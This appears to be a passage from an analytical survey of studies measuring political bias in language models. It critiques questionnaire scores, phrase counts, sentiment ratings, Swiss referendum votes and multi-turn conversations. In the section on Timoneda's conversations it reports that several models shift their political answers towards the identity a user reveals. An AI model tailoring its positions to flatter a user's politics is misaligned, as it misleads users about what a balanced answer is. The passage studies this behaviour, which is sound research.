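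Other researchers use the same kind of check. *MindShift* (2025) pushed models towards or away from the traits measured by the MMPI, a long-established personality questionnaire. Scores for the large conversational models moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time, and *MindShift* concludes that the questionnaire is valid for language models.

That conclusion is too strong. A person told to answer like a conservative would also get a conservative score, which would show that the test can detect conservative answers but not what the person believes. Rozado's check is more convincing because he changed the models' training rather than just their instructions. But his training data also included answers to political questions, written by GPT-3.5 to lean left or right, so the models had been trained on something close to the test.

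Rozado's experiment shows that the tests can detect deliberate partisan training, but not that an ordinary chatbot's score reflects how it handles politics outside a questionnaire. *The Invisible Coalition Partner* (2026) finds that the usual left-wing lean does not extend to Swiss referendum questions.

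## Test scores compared with what models write and decide

In 2024 Rozado began to study what models write without a list of answers to choose from. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, he gives two reasons for the change. Making a model choose from a list may not reflect how people use chatbots, and much of the earlier research concentrated on American issues.

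A questionnaire score would be more useful if it predicted how a model behaves. That behaviour could be writing freely, such as suggesting ideas on housing policy, answering yes or no to a real proposal, or taking an action with consequences, such as rejecting a job application. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes a model's stated preferences, which are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, from its revealed preferences, which are the choices it makes in detailed scenarios. The terms come from economics, but the analogy is loose because a model gives up nothing when it picks an option in a scenario, whereas a shopper has to pay for the product they choose.

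### The European study

The Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank, published Rozado's full European study, *The Politics of AI*, on 28 October 2024. Rozado (2024) asked 24 models for 30 policy recommendations on each of 20 topics for the European Union, which produced 14,400 texts, and did the same for the United Kingdom. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the political leaning of each text. More than 80% of the recommendations leaned left for both the EU and the UK. On housing, most conversational models emphasised social housing and rent control, while RightWingGPT wrote about developers, construction and supply.

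Asking for policy recommendations may itself favour left-wing answers. One reader of Rozado's post argued that left-wing writers tell governments what to do far more often than right-wing writers, so a list of policy recommendations will tend to be left-wing whoever writes it. A model can answer the same request with market-based proposals, as RightWingGPT did, but Rozado had trained it to do so.

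He also asked the models about politicians, parties and ideologies, and GPT-4o-mini rated the sentiment of each reply as −1 (negative), 0 or +1 (positive). The table gives the averages for conversational models, and the gap for base models where Rozado reports one.

| Subject | Left | Right | Gap | Gap in base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, 2000–2022 | +0.48 | +0.36 | 0.12 | |
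| Political parties | +0.71 | +0.15 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.79 | +0.24 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Far left and far right | +0.06 | −0.77 | 0.83 | 0.28 |

The gap for leaders is small and follows no consistent pattern across the 15 countries. The other gaps are large, but sentiment is an ambiguous measure of bias. An accurate account of a party with several corruption convictions would get a low sentiment score, and "far left" and "far right" may not refer to equally extreme movements.

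### Four methods in one report

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, published Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* in January 2025. In it, Rozado examines 20 conversational models, six base models, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 American topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, judges and journalists, for a total of 5,160 texts per model.

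The first method compares the wording of these texts with speeches in the US Congress from 2010 to 2022. To find phrases typical of one party, Rozado calculated a chi-squared statistic for every two-word phrase:

χ² = N(ad − bc)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where a and b are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, c and d are the parties' totals for all other phrases, and N is the sum of all four. He kept the 1,000 highest-scoring phrases for each party, such as "gun violence" for the Democrats and "southern border" for the Republicans. He had first removed phrases that the New York Times rarely or never used, to avoid congressional jargon.

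He then measured how far each model's use of these phrases was from each party's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of phrase i in the two sets of texts and mᵢ is the average of the two shares. The divergence is zero when the shares are identical. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means that its wording is closer to the Democrats'. All 20 conversational models had negative scores.

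To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and compared the results with the company AllSides' ratings of the outlets' bias. The correlation was 0.80, which is good evidence that the method can distinguish left-leaning from right-leaning text. But the correlation doesn't show that a score of zero is neutral, because it would still be 0.80 if every outlet's score moved towards the Democrats by the same amount.

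Rozado himself gives a reason to doubt the zero point. Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". His models fit this explanation, since LeftWingGPT used far more Democratic phrases while RightWingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones. He calls this speculative because everyday language is hard to characterize. The average score of the outlets that AllSides places in the centre would have been a better zero point.

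In the second method, GPT-4o-mini labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. In the third, it rated the sentiment of the comments on public figures. The fourth used three questionnaires, each run ten times per model: the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test. All four methods put the conversational models left of centre on average. Base models leaned slightly left in their writing but again scored near the centre on the questionnaires.

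The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be. The phrase counts use the same texts that GPT-4o-mini labelled, so if asking for policy recommendations draws out left-wing proposals, that will affect both the counts and the labels.

### Turning four scores into one ranking

The four methods use different units, so Rozado converted each result to a z-score:

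z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's score, μ is the average over the models and σ is the standard deviation. The index is the plain average of a model's four z-scores. Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, came out as the least biased conversational model, followed by Grok Beta. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash came out as the most biased.

Standardising the scores removes the neutral point. Three models that score −6, −4 and −2 get the same z-scores as three that score 1, 3 and 5, although the first three are all on the left and the other three are all on the right. The index can therefore rank models, but the claim that even the best-placed ones lean left has to come from the original scores.

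Rozado also chose to weight the methods equally, and he accepts that a different mixture might give a different ranking. GPT-4o-mini provides the labels for half of the index, and GPT-3.5 interprets the questionnaire answers for another quarter. Only the phrase counts don't use a language model as judge. Rozado cites evidence that such models label text about as well as people do, but political slant may be harder to label. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that language models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

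Four of the five models with the least measured bias are small open models with two to seven billion parameters. Rozado warns that incoherent text can make base models look less biased than they are. The same could be true of weak conversational models.

In a later update, dated 22 April 2025, Rozado went back to four questionnaires, with the caveat that they are only one way to explore a model's politics. According to Hein (2025), in *LLMs are left-leaning models*, he tested Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Grok 3 was closest to the centre on three of the four tests.

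### What readers make of the writing

People, rather than a language model, can judge the slant of models' answers. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) collected open-ended answers on 30 political topics from 24 models and showed them in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements. The respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

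This is the best independent support for Rozado's general finding, because it uses neither a questionnaire score nor an automated judge. Its scale also has a meaningful midpoint, where readers see no slant. Readers can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one, but the researchers mostly chose questions that facts alone can't settle because they involve values, such as whether to keep the death penalty.

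The study does not support Rozado's ranking of companies. Respondents rated Google's models as the least slanted and xAI's as the second furthest left, whereas Rozado had put two Gemini models at the biased end of his list and Grok near the least biased end. The rankings conflict on which company's chatbot is the most neutral, but neither is necessarily wrong, because the two studies used different questions and partly different model versions.

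The political slant of a model's free writing also depends on the prompt. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the Washington Post put political questions to six leading chatbots in 2026 and found that most of them leaned left. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with changes. Under the newspaper's conditions, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-wing arguments in 38.0% of its answers. The share fell to 16.7% without the word limit, to 9.3% without any system prompt (the general instructions given to the model), and to zero without fringe questions as well. A word limit can make a model look partisan, much as a forced choice can, because a short answer leaves little room for a second side.

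Results also depend on the country and benchmark chosen. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most models ended up near the middle of the Swedish parties' positions, and only Grok deviated strongly, on migration, crime and gender. A text in the middle of Swedish politics could easily look left-wing to an American reader, so this finding doesn't contradict the American result.

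### Votes on real proposals

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether a questionnaire predicts how a model votes. Barmettler gave 66 models Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to read the government's official summaries of 48 federal referenda from 2021 to 2026 and vote yes or no on each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, leaving eight models.

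For each model, Barmettler ranked six parties from left to right and correlated that order with the model's agreement with each party. On Smartvote the average correlation was −0.77, so agreement generally fell towards the right. On the referenda it was +0.34, and five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. Between Smartvote and the referenda, agreement with the Social Democrats dropped by 37 percentage points and agreement with the centre-right FDP by 6. The correlation rose for all eight models (p = 0.008).

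Barmettler also tested whether the models further left on Smartvote voted further left. The correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.55), and Barmettler concludes that a model's questionnaire position doesn't predict its votes. But with only eight models, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.81 to 0.55, which is compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The models' Smartvote positions were also very similar, and such small differences are poor predictors of votes. The shift towards the centre is much better supported than the lack of correlation.

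Several features of the experiment could have contributed to that shift. The models had to answer with a single word, so the votes were forced choices, like answers to the Political Compass Test. Smartvote offers four answers and a referendum only two. Barmettler argues that reducing Smartvote to two answers would lower agreement overall without reversing its direction, but accepts that the effect of the scale can't be fully separated from a real change in behaviour.

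Some models also tended to vote no. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that nearly always votes no will seem further from them. The other six models voted yes about half the time, so this tendency can't explain the whole result.

A more serious problem is that the models may have memorised the results. Most of the votes took place before the models' release, and GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 47 of 48 cases. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on later votes, but two of the models had only eight of those each. Barmettler also argues that memorised outcomes couldn't explain the shift because an outcome doesn't determine which party a model agrees with, but over many votes it does. A model that repeated every outcome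 would agree most with the party that won most often, which in Swiss referenda is usually a party near the centre. Repeating the party comparison on later referenda alone would help to settle whether memorisation explains the shift.

Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they face concrete trade-offs. However, Smartvote also includes questions about concrete policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Its questions came with arguments for and against, while the main referendum condition gave only a summary. The experiment shows that two reasonable instruments can produce different results for the same models, but it doesn't establish that concreteness is the reason.

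### Conversations in which a refusal counts

Everyday users rarely ask a model for a one-word vote, and a model can decline to take a side. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six systems on five topics, including abortion. A scripted user revealed a political identity over several turns of small talk, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models classified and scored the replies. An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal, and Timoneda analysed refusals as a separate result.

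When the user revealed nothing beforehand, five of the six systems refused at least 98% of the time. Only GPT-5.5 regularly took a position, and its answers averaged 6.79 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

The next table covers the conversations in which the user revealed an identity. The last column gives the average movement towards the user's side per step on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

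| System | Refusals | Answers scored | Movement per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 649 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 178 | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 135 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 122 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 65 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0 | |

Models with similar refusal rates can treat users differently. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5% or less of its answers to any other group. Grok refused all groups about equally often, but when it answered, its averages ranged from 0.07 to 4.05 depending on the user, always on the restrictive side. Mistral's averages ranged from 6.65 to 8.35. DeepSeek mostly declined to answer the direct question, but its earlier replies had leaned towards what the user was saying.

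An average score hides most of the change in a model's answers from one user to another. With every refusal counted as a 5, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 average 5.10 and 4.72, so both look moderate. Among the answers that took a position, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still shifted its answers towards conservative users but no longer towards liberal ones.

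The estimates for the systems that rarely answered are fragile. If all the missing answers had gone against the pattern, only GPT's movement on abortion would remain. The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems studied, but the main results hold with either judge alone. The behaviour varied by topic. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek answered most questions, while Claude refused nearly all of them. Still, these conversations are closer to ordinary use than the one-sentence introductions in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, and they confirm that a model's political answers can depend on who is asking.

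### Actions with consequences

None of these studies tests a political action with consequences. Rozado's writing tasks, the American and Swedish studies and Timoneda's conversations all examine free writing, and in Barmettler's referenda the models only state how they would vote. In the four-method report, Rozado warns that political bias could directly affect what AI agents do once they make decisions and use tools on people's behalf, but he doesn't test this there. His study of hiring decisions, posted in May 2025, comes closer, but it concerned gender and the order of the candidates rather than politics.

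A real user might follow a chatbot's voting advice. In a Danish study in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several chatbots a questionnaire for election candidates and then asked them to suggest parties for fictitious voters. All the models scored in the centre or to the left of it on the questionnaire, but a left-of-centre score would not have predicted their recommendations. They disproportionately often recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the centrist Moderates and the Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never gave either of two centre-right parties, the Conservatives and Venstre, as a first choice.
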